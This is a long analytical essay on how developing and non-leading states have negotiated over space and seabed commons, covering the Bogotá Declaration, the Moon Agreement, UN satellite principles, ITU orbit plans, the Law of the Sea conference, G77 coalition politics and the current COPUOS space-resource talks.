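Article 44 of the ITU Constitution mentions the special needs of developing countries and "the geographical situation of particular countries". ITU members added both phrases to their basic treaty in 1982, six years after the Bogotá Declaration. The Declaration may have prompted the additions, but the timing alone does not prove it.

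Much of the surrounding language is older than the Bogotá Declaration. A resolution of the ITU's 1971 space conference stated that all countries have equal rights to the orbit, and that registering a frequency should not give anyone permanent priority. The 1973 Convention described orbits and frequencies as limited natural resources and referred to equitable access. The Bogotá Declaration quoted that passage and complained that states were not honouring it.

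The mention of developing countries' needs could also have come from the 1970 seabed Declaration, which contains similar wording, or from the same demand that developing countries were making across the UN in the 1970s.

There is a better case that the Bogotá Declaration influenced the phrase about geography. Grove records that in 1977 and 1978 Mexico, which rejected sovereignty over the orbit, called for a legal regime that took account of "the special interests of the equatorial states". Brazil wanted rules that safeguarded all states, particularly those under the orbit. Belgium said that the equatorial countries' concerns were not absurd and deserved examination within the 1967 treaty. These statements are direct evidence that the Declaration changed what other governments were willing to discuss.

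The available evidence does not show that the Bogotá Declaration produced the 1982 wording. The phrase "geographical situation" does not refer to the equator, and could equally describe a country at high latitude, where satellites sit low in the sky, or one with heavy rain. Settling the matter would require records of who proposed the phrase and why. The declaration probably helped make geography a respectable subject and had little to do with the language on equity.

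### The Moon Agreement borrows from the seabed

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement has a much clearer precedent in the 1970 Declaration, which the General Assembly had adopted nine years earlier. The Declaration called for a seabed regime that would provide for orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities and equitable sharing. Article 11 lists the same four purposes in the same order for a future regime on the Moon, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

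The drafters made changes that suited the space powers. When states share benefits, they must give special consideration to developing countries, but also to countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. Under Article 11, the common heritage principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", so a government could accept the principle for the Moon without accepting whatever it came to mean for the seabed.

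The most important compromise was about timing. The parties agreed to set up a regime to govern mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". They therefore didn't have to design an institution for an industry that did not exist, but they set no date and named nobody to decide when mining was close enough to feasible. Martinez and Johnson note that the regime has never been set up.

They see the Moon Agreement as a mistake in principle. The Outer Space Treaty gives every state the freedom to use space. They read it as also preventing anyone from owning space, and they read Article 11 of the Agreement as making the Moon the property of humanity. But common heritage can also mean that nobody owns a resource and states manage it together. Their evidence that governments change their minds about commons as they gain capability is more persuasive. They cite a study of space cooperation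 agreements in which countries with a higher income per head used less language about commons. A correlation between countries does not show that individual governments change their minds, but it is what one would expect if they did.

The 1979 Moon Agreement shows that making a claim early is not enough. Lunar mining was then as remote as seabed mining had been in 1970, yet the leading space powers did not join. Twelve Americans had already walked on the Moon, so it was no longer uncertain who would get there first. Governments had also spent six years negotiating over the seabed and could see what they might lose under a common heritage regime.

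### Claiming for everyone, or claiming territory

A negotiator for a non-leading state can claim a resource on behalf of all states or claim part of it for their own. A claim on behalf of all states wins more votes because no government has to accept another's ownership, but it is vague. An early sign of trouble is a leading state voting for the text and then announcing an interpretation that leaves its plans unchanged, as the United States did after 1970.

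A territorial claim is precise enough that anyone could work out which satellites needed Colombia's permission. The states making it could also collect rent, whereas a share in humanity's common heritage may never pay any. But a territorial claim gives every other state a reason to object, and the clearest sign that it has failed is opposition from countries that share the grievance behind it.

A territorial claim can gain acceptance when other states are able to make the same one. The Truman Proclamation became the model for a general rule on continental shelves, which any coastal state could invoke and enforce by policing oil rigs off its own shore. By contrast, the equator crosses only about a dozen countries, and none of the seven that claimed segments of geostationary orbit could remove a satellite from its segment. They could in principle have interfered with satellites from the ground,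 but would have risked disrupting services they used themselves. A negotiator considering this kind of claim should therefore count the states that could make the same one, and ask what they could do to anyone who ignored it.

For most non-leading states, the general claim is the better choice if they use the early period to make it more specific. The 1970 Declaration came with a date for a treaty conference but no rule for the years before the treaty. The 1969 vote suggests that adding one would have cost support, though a milder rule, such as a duty to notify or consult before mining, might have been acceptable. The Moon Agreement postponed the main bargain until mining was about to start. By then, the leading states will know who stands to gain and will have much more to lose by sharing.

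## Choosing a forum and a voting rule

A non-leading state can usually take its claim to more than one body. The UN General Assembly is the easiest place to win a vote, because developing states have had a majority there since the 1960s, but its resolutions on space and the seabed are only recommendations. Other forums can produce binding rules but give the leading states more ways to block a text.

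| Forum | Who can block | What binds | What a dissenter can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Half of the states voting, or just over a third on important questions | Almost nothing outside the UN's own budget and procedures | The whole resolution |
| COPUOS, the UN space committee | Any member | Only a treaty, and only for states that ratify it | Non-binding principles, although it will have agreed to them |
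| ITU conference | Half of the members voting | The revised Radio Regulations, for members that accept them | Points on which it enters a reservation, at the risk of interference |
| Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea | Just over a third of the states voting, once attempts at consensus have failed | The whole treaty, for states that ratify it | The whole treaty if it stays out, except for rules that become custom |

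A reservation is a formal statement that a state does not accept part of an agreement. Custom is law that binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law, whether or not they have signed anything.

Blocking a text leaves the existing law in place. In space, that law allows most activities that no treaty forbids, so deadlock usually suits the states with satellites. A state without satellites has the same veto in COPUOS but can use it only to stop a text that would make its position worse.

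### Television broadcasting: a text passed by vote

By the early 1970s, many governments wanted the right to refuse foreign satellite television. In 1972, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have required the receiving state's consent. The United States saw a consent requirement as a licence for censorship, and cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution that year asking the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) to draft principles.

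COPUOS failed to reach consensus in ten years of talks. Supporters of a consent rule then took their text to the General Assembly, which could vote on it. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) set out what a state had to do before it started or authorised an international service:

1. Notify the intended receiving states without delay.
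2. Promptly consult any of them that asks.
3. Start the service only after doing so, and on the basis of agreements or arrangements that conform to ITU rules.

The text uses "shall" for these duties, while most of the other paragraphs use "should". It exempts unavoidable overspill, the part of a signal that crosses a border because no beam can follow the border exactly, and leaves that to the ITU.

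UNOOSA, the UN's space office, records 107 votes for the principles, 13 against and 13 abstentions. *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) notes that the resolution passed against the votes of Western states. The United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany were among those that voted against it. The Soviet Union voted in favour, so the majority overruled only some of the leading states, but these included the states whose companies were most likely to broadcast abroad.

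Broadcasters largely ignored the consent rule. From 1989, the Astra satellites, run by a Luxembourg company, carried channels aimed at viewers in other European countries. That year, European governments agreed on common content rules and, in return, free reception across borders, which is close to the opposite of prior consent. In Asia, the Hong Kong service STAR TV began broadcasting across much of the continent in 1991 without first negotiating agreements with all the governments whose countries it reached.

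Some of those governments got part of what they wanted by other means. China restricted private ownership of satellite dishes in 1993. In 1994 News Corporation, which had taken control of STAR TV, dropped the BBC's news channel from STAR's broadcasts to China. China's leverage came from its market and did not depend on the resolution.

### Remote sensing: a text passed by consensus

States photographed by satellite also began by asking for a right of consent. They worried that a foreign mining company negotiating a concession might know more about their mineral deposits than they did. In 1974 Argentina and Brazil proposed a treaty under which nobody could survey a state's natural resources from space without its permission. France and the Soviet Union suggested a narrower rule that would have allowed surveys but restricted what the surveying state could share with others.

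The United States, whose Landsat satellites had been taking pictures since 1972, opposed both ideas. The demand for consent gradually dropped out of the COPUOS drafts. France launched its own commercial imaging satellite, SPOT, in February 1986. The General Assembly adopted the remote sensing principles without a vote that December.

The UN principles on remote sensing give a photographed state access to raw and processed data about its territory "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms", as soon as the data exist. It also gets access on the same terms to any analysis of its territory held by a state that takes part in remote sensing. A sensing state must consult it on request about opportunities to take part, and must share information that could help to prevent environmental harm or natural disasters. But the photographed state cannot stop a satellite from photographing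 it, and has no right to see the data before other buyers do. The principles cover only sensing for managing resources, land use and the environment, so they exclude spy satellites.

Leading states have largely kept to these terms. American law, for example, requires licensed operators of private imaging satellites to offer foreign governments unenhanced data about their own territory on reasonable terms. Since 2000, space agencies have also run a scheme that provides free satellite images after major disasters.

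The one well-known limit on satellite images of a particular country came from outside the UN. In 1996, the US Congress barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign sellers. Israel got this protection through its relationship with the United States, a leading state.

### Comparing the two results

The broadcasting principles, adopted by majority vote, gave non-leading states most of what they had asked for, but the leading broadcasters disregarded them. The remote sensing principles, adopted by consensus, gave non-leading states much less, but the leading states mostly complied. The remote sensing principles did better on two of the three tests of success, conduct and benefits, and worse on wording.

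Consensus may not have made the leading states behave differently. A state is likely to comply with a text after removing everything it would not have done anyway. US law had required non-discriminatory sales of unenhanced satellite data since 1984, two years before the principles. The principles probably added some protection against a later change of policy, since a government that wanted to refuse data to a poor country would have had to go back on a text it had accepted.

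Apart from voting, the two activities also differed in how far an affected state could enforce its wishes. A broadcaster needs viewers with dishes, and usually advertisers or subscribers, so a receiving state has some means of enforcement, while a photographed state has almost none. If consent was out of reach for broadcasting, it was even less likely for remote sensing in any forum.

A text adopted by majority vote makes sense if its supporters can act on it themselves, as when governments rely on it to justify restrictions at home, or if they want to put a position on record for later talks. If they need the leading state to do something, such as hand over data, they need its agreement. It is a warning sign if every state expected to carry out the duty votes no in a majority forum, or if leading states in a consensus forum accept the text quickly and change nothing.

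### The ITU: majorities whose decisions are harder to ignore

States that wanted a right of consent to broadcasts had already done better at the ITU. Its 1971 space conference required broadcasting satellites to use all available technical means to reduce their signal over other countries as far as practicable, unless those countries had agreed to it. The 1977 plan for satellite television gave countries their own orbital positions and frequencies. Ronalds wrote in *Plugging-in the Third World* that this let in prior consent "by the back door". A broadcaster could not use the band to reach a country unless that country's government made its frequencies available.

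These treaty rules dealt with interference, which satellite operators had to take seriously. But they did not mention programme content and covered only the bands set aside for satellite broadcasting. As receivers improved, Astra and STAR TV reached homes through bands meant for ordinary communications links.

Ronalds, a former deputy director of the US government's Voice of America, wrote before the ITU's 1979 general conference, the first at which developing countries would be a majority of the 154 countries invited. Some Americans wanted to leave if the majority imposed a fixed plan for dividing up frequencies and orbits. Senator Harrison Schmitt suggested a new organisation that would allocate them by "capability, use and need".

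Ronalds thought this threat would work for the seabed but not for radio. The United States had the capital and technology to mine the seabed alone, but if it rejected the ITU's decisions, its allies would probably not follow, and much of the radio spectrum might become unusable. American delegates could try to head off demands before the vote, but ignoring the result would be risky. A reservation offered limited protection, because it could exempt the United States from a rule without stopping other countries from transmitting on its frequencies.

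Dizard notes in *The Role of International Satellite Networks* that the ITU's frequency board could not enforce the results of coordination, even against a government that was clearly causing interference. ITU votes therefore mattered mainly when enough operators expected others to follow the rules.

Even with a majority, developing countries had to compromise. Dizard recounts that in 1979 they won a resolution that called for a conference on access to the geostationary orbit and implied national rights to it. The United States and other satellite powers had some success in keeping the planning method open.

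An organization of states also tends to settle questions of access by giving every state something. According to Dizard, no more than 10 per cent of ITU members needed direct access to orbits and frequencies, or would need it in the foreseeable future. Most used shared systems, whose representatives attended the conferences without a vote. Ronalds complained that at a 1974 conference on maritime radio, developing countries had insisted on short-wave frequencies for states with no ships or coastline. Reserving access for the future can be worthwhile, but a delegation should check whether its country needs its own frequencies or cheaper service from someone else's satellite.

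### The law of the sea package

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea tried to get the leading states to accept seabed rules they disliked by putting those rules in the same treaty as navigation rules they badly wanted.

Many coastal states were extending their territorial seas from 3 nautical miles to 12, which would put more than 100 straits entirely within territorial waters. Under the existing rules for such waters, submarines had to travel on the surface and foreign aircraft had no right to fly over. The United States, the Soviet Union and other maritime powers wanted a stronger right of passage through straits that would let their navies and air forces go through without asking permission.

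Coastal states, many of them developing countries, wanted the 12-mile territorial sea and control of fish and minerals out to 200 miles. Archipelagos such as Indonesia and Fiji wanted authority over the waters between their islands. The G77 also wanted an international authority for deep-seabed mining, with its own mining company.

The conference used several rules to hold these demands together:

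- Delegates agreed in 1974 not to vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus.
- If they did vote, the treaty needed two-thirds of the states voting, and that had to include a majority of the states taking part in the session.
- From 1975, committee chairs produced single negotiating texts. A delegation that wanted a change had to win support for it, so whoever wrote the first version had considerable influence.
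- The final treaty allowed no reservations except where it expressly permitted them. A government could not ratify the chapter on straits and leave out the one on mining.

Small states could do well under this system. Nandan and colleagues record that Nandan, who represented Fiji, drafted the single text on coastal waters and navigation for the committee's chairman. He also co-chaired a private group with Britain that negotiated the compromise on straits, which gave ships and aircraft a right of transit passage that coastal states cannot suspend. Coastal states got their 12-mile territorial sea and 200-mile economic zone, and the G77 got its seabed authority.

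In April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, and the conference adopted the Convention by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. The United States objected mostly to the mining terms, while Turkey and Venezuela opposed it mainly because of disputes over maritime boundaries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. The Convention opened for signature in Jamaica on 10 December, the day the General Assembly adopted the broadcasting principles, and the United States did not sign.

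### How the package came apart

Suppose a maritime power gains 60 from a treaty's navigation rules and loses 25 from its seabed terms. If it can get the navigation rules only by joining, it gains 35 overall and should accept. But if it can get navigation rights worth 50 without joining, joining adds only 10 in navigation benefits, less than the 25 it loses on the seabed terms. It will stay out unless someone reduces that loss.

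Delegates had settled most of the navigation text several years before the conference ended, and governments were starting to treat it as law. In March 1983, President Reagan said that the United States would accept and follow the Convention's balance of interests on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight. He also offered to recognise other states' rights in their coastal waters if they recognised American rights there, and he proclaimed an American 200-mile zone.

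The G77 and the conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, replied that the Convention was a package and states could not choose only the parts they liked. Iran had declared on signing that only parties could claim new rights such as transit passage. Iran's legal argument was reasonable, because the negotiations had produced transit passage in that form and little earlier practice supported it.

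Few coastal states had a strong reason to enforce the argument. They would have had to obstruct American warships, at some risk, to obtain mining terms that might never earn them anything. Most also already had what they mainly wanted from the Convention. Many had claimed 200-mile zones during the negotiations, and in 1985 the International Court of Justice found that such zones had become part of customary law. The coastal members of the G77 could therefore keep their fish and offshore oil even if the seabed authority never opened.

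Seabed mining depended on the treaty more than any other part of the bargain, because custom cannot set up an authority or issue a licence. Non-members could easily use the navigation rules once they were written down. The link between the two would have held better if the leading states had also needed something that only the new institution could provide. An ITU registration comes closer to meeting that condition, since a government needs a new one for each satellite network. A negotiator who wants to link two subjects should therefore ask whether the other side could get its half through state practice alone, and watch for states acting on that half before the treaty is in force.

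### Consensus on sharing the benefits of space

By 1992 the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS had a regular agenda item on using space for the benefit of all states (United Nations, 1992). A group of developing countries wanted firmer duties to cooperate and share technology. France and Germany later proposed an alternative that left cooperation up to the states involved.

The General Assembly adopted the resulting declaration without a vote on 13 December 1996. It asks space powers to promote cooperation with particular attention to developing countries, but it is hard to break because it also says that states "are free to determine all aspects of their participation". It is at least still used as a reference, and Egypt's draft for the UN General Assembly's *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2024) recalls it before any other resolution.

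Even the phrase "developing countries", which is in the declaration's title, is now in dispute. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected it in favour of "countries in special situations". China and several others insisted on keeping it. COPUOS now has 110 members, any of which can block a decision, and Martinez says texts have to be "watered down" to get agreement. In June the committee could not agree on its annual report, so it had no agreed agenda for 2027.

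The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the transcript of the session's last day, shows that one state's objection can hold up a text. Ukraine proposed a sentence about a regional training centre hosted by the academy of Roscosmos, the Russian space corporation. Russia objected, and the chair set the sentence aside.

Consensus still has defenders among non-leading states. In Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS*, Hasan Abbas, a Pakistani delegate who used to coordinate the G77 on space, discusses why consensus makes agreements last. The remote sensing principles support that view, although they date from when the committee had about half as many members as it has now.

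### The current talks on space resources

COPUOS is now negotiating principles for mining the Moon and other bodies in space. The United States gave its companies rights to the resources they extract in a 2015 law, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed their own laws. In 2021 the United States told the committee that it saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive international regime, according to Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021). The United States would support a working group if members could agree on a pragmatic plan for its work.

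Under the mandate set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the working group is to produce "initial recommended principles" by 2027. COPUOS must agree on them by consensus, and the General Assembly may then adopt them. The mandate mentions benefit-sharing only as a subject for possible later work. Benefit-sharing came up anyway and was still among the open issues in May 2025, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025).

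The group's chair and vice-chair circulated a first draft in March 2025. In July, *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) used colours to distinguish between the original wording, changes made in meetings, and proposals the group had not yet discussed in detail.

One disputed proposal says that extracting space resources does not inherently constitute national appropriation, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists it among the proposals on which there was no common understanding. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration that the United States and seven partners signed outside the UN in 2020, contain almost the same sentence. The supporters had therefore agreed on the wording among themselves before bringing it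 to a forum where others could object.

In April 2026 the group planned up to six more meetings before its 2027 session and aimed to reach consensus that year, as its chair reported in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The first meeting took place on 24 September. Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that a new consolidated draft keeps, merges or drops the earlier alternatives. Governments can still change the draft, and the principles will not be binding.

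A state without a space programme can reject the sentence on extraction, or agree to it only if the text includes a clause about sharing benefits. Its veto gives it the most leverage if the mining states want UN approval to reassure investors. Those states may not concede much to get that approval, since companies can already get licences under national law. If the talks fail, those laws and the Artemis Accords will remain the most detailed rules available.

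## Holding a coalition together and matching the other side's expertise

About 150 states took part in the law of the sea conference, and the treaty needed two-thirds of the votes. The G77 had 114 members by the late 1970s, so it could pass a text alone. But if every state voted and none outside the group supported the text, losing 15 members would have left the G77 short.

In *The Group of 77 at the United Nations*, Friedman and Williams (1979) describe how the group worked and where it was starting to split. The G77 published little about its internal meetings, so they relied heavily on personal accounts. Friedman had served with the US delegation as a congressional staff representative, which may have influenced their view of the group's radicals.

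### How the group set its positions

The G77 had African, Asian and Latin American regional groups. For the conference, it also set up a general caucus and a smaller group for each committee. Peru's delegate, Alvaro de Soto, coordinated the seabed group.

Friedman and Williams reconstruct a typical seabed caucus from participants' reports. Before a public session begins, the members have to decide who may mine. Algeria wants the future seabed authority to be the only operator, and Tanzania, Libya and Tunisia agree. Singapore replies that no mining will happen unless private companies can mine alongside the authority. During a recess, both camps lobby countries without a firm view, such as Chad and Madagascar. With five minutes left, the coordinator proposes a system open to both the authority and companies, and nearly everyone votes for it. The group has 20 to 30 moderate leaders and only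 6 to 10 radical ones, and most of the other members defer to the moderates.

Edward Miles, an academic who observed the 1975 session in Geneva, saw almost the opposite. Algeria and Tanzania took the initiative, with China's support, and the moderates kept quiet for fear of being called tools of Western imperialism. Algeria wanted to tie the seabed to the New International Economic Order, a campaign to change world trade and finance in favour of developing countries. A failed conference would have done little harm to that campaign.

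In both accounts a few delegations decided and the rest followed. Miles found that many delegates had no formal instructions from their governments. Most expected the authority's running costs, and compensation for countries with competing mines, to use up nearly all the revenue. Their indifference made unity easy but left them little reason to defend the common position once that required sacrifices.

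Friedman and Williams blame "ideological extremists" for distorting the talks. Ranganathan (2024) objects in *The seabed and the South* that the usual history of the seabed rules erases the radical alternatives that Third World diplomats proposed. The radicals may also have helped the moderates, since a system open to companies looks like a concession only if someone is demanding that companies be banned.

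Unity brought the group some gains. Its members held the conference presidency and the chairs of two of the three main committees, while Western states held none of these posts. The posts mattered because the chairs controlled the negotiating texts. The group also won a rule that foreign research ships need the coastal state's consent. Its members feared that rich countries would use "pure" science to prospect for oil, much as they feared surveys by satellite. The caucus could agree on the consent rule in minutes because no member stood to lose, and the Soviet Union wanted the same rule.

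### Who gained from which demand

Seabed mining divided the members much more. The table shows what each group wanted and what a leading state could offer to win it over.

| Members | What they wanted | What a leading state could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based producers, including Chile, Peru, Zaire, Zambia, Gabon and Brazil | Limits on seabed output, and compensation for lost exports | Support for compensation |
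| Importers of the same metals | Plentiful, cheap metal | Early mining by private companies |
| Landlocked states and those with short coasts or small continental shelves | Mining revenue, routes to the sea and a share of their neighbours' fish | Quiet support against their coastal neighbours |
| States with long coasts | Control of resources out to 200 miles, or a full territorial sea of that width | Recognition of an economic zone, but not of a territorial sea |
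| Radical governments, led by Algeria | An authority with a monopoly on mining | Very little |

Production limits helped exporters at the expense of importers and would have reduced the revenue available to everyone else. Compensation would have come out of the same revenue. Even the most ambitious project, a publicly owned mining company called the Enterprise, threatened some of the group's own members. Thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states proposed the Enterprise in 1971. Two years earlier, a UN study had warned that large mineral sales by an international agency could compete with mines on land, as the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the "Enterprise"* (2002) records.

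Seabed mining threatened some producers more than others. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) describes a representative mine that would produce about 39,000 tonnes of nickel, 34,000 tonnes of copper and 3,900 tonnes of cobalt a year. World copper output was more than 7 million tonnes, so one such mine would hardly have affected Chile or Zambia. But the world produced only a few tens of thousands of tonnes of cobalt, much of it in Zaire, and the same mine could have increased that output by more than a tenth. It would have sold no manganese, Gabon's main concern, although mines of other designs might have. A leading state could therefore have satisfied the copper producers with fairly small concessions and left Zaire to argue alone.

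Landlocked and coastal states disagreed about where the common seabed should begin, because the further out coastal states extended their zones, the less was left to share. The landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states, which included rich countries such as Austria, numbered more than 50, enough to block a treaty. They had some reason to distrust their partners in the G77. Venezuela, for example, refused to let neighbouring Caribbean islands fish its surplus stocks.

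### A computer model of a mine

The G77 had its own legal experts. In August 1979 they prepared a statement against national seabed mining laws, and Carias (1979) circulated it in the name of more than 119 states in *Letter dated 23 August 1979 from the Chairman*. The experts said that such laws would breach good faith during the negotiations and that other countries would not recognise them. The United States still passed a seabed mining law in 1980.

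Most delegations had no detailed information of their own on the economics of mining. They needed it to set fees, because too high a fee would stop mining and too low a fee would give the resource away. The opening proposals that India and the United States made in 1977 seemed to assume very different profits.

The best-known remedy was a model built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering. Lance Antrim, one of the builders, tells its history in a chapter of Nyhart's *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (1985). The model grew out of a graduate thesis on how regulation affects mining investment. At first the calculations took more than a day by hand. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid MIT to expand the model and put it on a computer, to help American officials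 design rules for American companies.

The user entered almost 200 values, such as water depth, metal content, distance to port, metal prices, wages and taxes. The program calculated the equipment needed, the costs and the income for each year. It then found the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate r at which a project exactly breaks even:

Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

Here Cₜ is the money coming in minus the money going out in year t. A company will usually invest only if r is well above what it pays to borrow.

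The standard case was a mine lifting 3 million tons of nodules a year from 18,000 feet. According to Doelling, it would cost about $560 million before earning anything and $100 million a year to run. It would bring in $258 million a year, two-thirds of it from nickel, for a return of 18.14 per cent. Most of the capital cost was for processing the ore on land, where the technology was more familiar.

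This return depended heavily on the assumptions. It fell by about nine percentage points if revenue was a quarter lower, and a two-year delay after the company had invested cut it to 12.95 per cent. The effect of delay helps explain why mining companies cared so much about the authority's power to hold up a project.

### How Koh's group used the model

Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the negotiating group on financial terms. The group spent its first year learning about mining, and by early 1978 its members understood the subject well but still disagreed about profits.

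James Sebenius, a US Commerce Department economist involved in the talks, had seen a draft of the model and recognised that it could compare complicated fee proposals. At first only the American side used it. In late 1978, the MIT team offered it to the whole conference on the recommendation of the head of the US delegation. They explained it at a Saturday workshop off UN grounds, hosted by a group of church organisations called the Neptune Group.

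Representatives of European mining companies criticised the model at the workshop. According to Antrim, this helped persuade developing countries that the model was not biased towards industry. Jens Evensen of Norway, whom those countries respected, then asked what the model predicted for his proposal and said he would revise the proposal in light of the answer.

In 1979 the MIT team ran a smaller version of the model on an Apple II computer during the New York session. The US delegation used the model to argue that the draft fees fell too heavily on mines with low profits. Koh's advisers tested scores of possible compromises, and the US delegation agreed that only Koh's group would see the results. The MIT team then tested the final options on six cases. The table shows four of those cases under the terms Koh recommended, a mixture of royalties and profit-sharing that took more from successful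 mines. Amounts are in millions of 1976 dollars.

| Case | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total paid to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High costs, metal prices rising slowly | 9.8% | 8.6% | 429 |
| Moderate costs and revenue | 15.4% | 13.8% | 574 |
| High costs, high revenue | 21.7% | 19.5% | 1,015 |
| Moderate costs, high revenue, prices rising faster | 26.6% | 23.9% | 1,964 |

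The two sides could also trade because they wanted different things. Developing countries looked mainly at the total they would receive, and companies at their income in the early years. For a company that discounts at 15 per cent, a payment of 100 costs about 50 in today's money if made in year 5, but only about 6 if made in year 20. Moving payments later therefore helped the company a great deal without reducing the total.

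They could also use their disagreement about profits. Suppose a payment of 100 is due only if a mine does very well. A government that thinks this 70 per cent likely values the promise at 70, while a company that thinks it 20 per cent likely expects to pay 20. They don't have to settle whose forecast is right to strike such a bargain, though one side will turn out to be wrong. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius's later study of the financial terms also considers differences in probability estimates and attitudes to risk. No commercial mining has begun, so the developing countries have received none of the payments in the table.

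### Whether the model moved both sides

Sebenius (1982) argues in *The computer as mediator* that a model that appears independent and credible can help negotiators learn, find joint gains and leave entrenched positions without "conceding" to an opponent. The fee talks fit this description. Each side had moved a long way from its 1977 position, and the terms hardly changed after 1979. When the United States reviewed the treaty, it drew up a long list of other objections but did not ask to change the fee terms. They remained in place until the 1994 Agreement set most of them aside.

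It is harder to say how much of the movement was due to the model. Sebenius and Antrim both helped use it, so they are not neutral witnesses. The industrialised countries began to soften their positions in early 1978, before other delegations had access to the model. Antrim attributes this partly to the MIT team's earlier work with the Americans, but Koh's year of teaching may have contributed as much. There is better evidence that the model affected the developing countries, whose resistance to the compromises weakened once their delegates could study the MIT report and question its authors.

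The model was American in origin and funding, and some of its builders had joined the US delegation. It earned trust because the team published its assumptions, let any delegation test a proposal and answered everyone's questions. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the main seabed committee, still objected in 1978 that calculations based on "fictitious data" were turning negotiators into "mere spectators".

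Engo was right to worry about the data. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) estimated that a mine of the same capacity would need a gross investment of almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the difference from MIT's $560 million. Both sides may therefore have agreed on figures that, like Pardo's in 1967, made mining look too profitable.

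Sebenius also accepts that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash. The first part of Sebenius's *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* is titled "Agreement in the small, disagreement in the large". Negotiators could use a model to calculate what a royalty would cost a mine, but not to decide who should control the seabed. The conference never settled that question to Washington's satisfaction.

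### Whether the group was weak or its interests had changed

The 1994 Agreement gave the industrialised countries much of what they wanted. The Policy Center for the New South's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at Forty* (2024) blames this partly on a "divided and overall poorly mobilized" G77. Nandan and colleagues point instead to ideological, political and economic changes since 1982 that made it timely to reopen the seabed terms. Nandan chaired the informal group that negotiated the Agreement, so he had reason to present it as a response to new conditions.

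The Agreement ended compulsory technology transfer and member states' duty to fund a mine for the Enterprise, but it provided for help to developing countries whose own mines suffer from seabed competition. This suggests that coalition members with a definite stake could still protect it, while few were willing to fight for the group's general demands. The help was also cheap to concede, because it comes from mining proceeds. Miles had found most members indifferent to mining as early as 1975, so their unwillingness to fight was not new. By the 1990s they had even less reason to hold out, since commercial mining was still remote and many governments had turned towards markets.

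### Signs that a coalition is failing

An open split usually comes late. In 1978 the conference president, Shirley Amerasinghe, lost Sri Lanka's accreditation, and the Latin American group tried to remove him. The Latin Americans wanted more influence for their own leader, and some coastal states thought Amerasinghe favoured landlocked ones. The African, Arab and Asian members defeated the attempt in a conference vote. Friedman and Williams call this the coalition's first public split.

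Side deals are an earlier sign. In a simplified example from Friedman and Williams, a copper producer and a state that wants a 200-mile territorial sea promise to support each other. A naval power then offers to back compensation for the producer if it stops supporting the 200-mile limit. The producer gains a powerful supporter, the coastal state loses an ally, and the naval power concedes something it cares about less than the territorial sea. A coordinator should be suspicious when a member stops pressing a shared demand just as a leading state starts to support that member's own request.

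It is also a bad sign if only a few members need a demand and the others cannot say what they get in return for supporting it. The coordinator can ask each delegation privately what it would give up to keep the demand. If most would give up nothing, the leading states will probably find this out too.

Dependence on the other side's figures is harder to notice, because an agreed number can look like progress. The coalition should check whether it can change the assumptions and run the calculation without its opponents seeing the results, as Koh's group could. The coalition also needs at least one estimate from another source. The International Seabed Authority (2022) again cites work by MIT for its current talks on mining payments, but that work includes a 2019 comparison of four economic models.

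## Reserving a share in advance: the satellite orbit plans

On satellites, non-leading states stayed united long enough to get much of what they had asked for. Two treaty plans now reserve orbital positions and frequencies for nearly every country. Governments agreed on the plan for television broadcasting in 1977 and 1983, and on the plan for ordinary communications links in 1988. The ITU publishes figures on the state of each country's share, so readers can check how useful the reservations have been.

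### The case for each method

The alternative to first come, first served is a plan, in which a conference divides positions and frequencies among all countries in advance.

Smith (1989), who was legal adviser to the American delegation in 1988, sets out both sides' arguments in *International Regulation of Satellite Telecommunications After the Space WARC*. Developing countries considered the filing system inherently discriminatory because it protected early users at the expense of later ones. Industrialised countries replied that satellites had flourished under it, since nobody would finance a satellite without firm protection for its frequencies.

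They also argued that a plan would waste the orbit by giving positions to countries that did not need them or could not use them, and that it would have to assume the technology of the day even though it might last for decades. They thought better engineering would make room for everyone who came later.

Engineers did keep making room, but newcomers had to take whatever was still free, which could cost more, as with the higher frequency bands in 1982. The objection that reserved shares go to waste is harder to answer, because other countries can use an idle share only if the plan lets them, and each network they add can increase interference for the country waiting to use its share.

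### The first plan, for television

The demand for plans is almost as old as communications satellites. At the ITU's 1963 space conference, Israel wanted to drop or modify the first-come rule, and Algeria, Kuwait and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) called for worldwide plans. The industrialised countries kept the rule. Smith cites one explanation, that developing countries' delegations were too small to follow all the committees.

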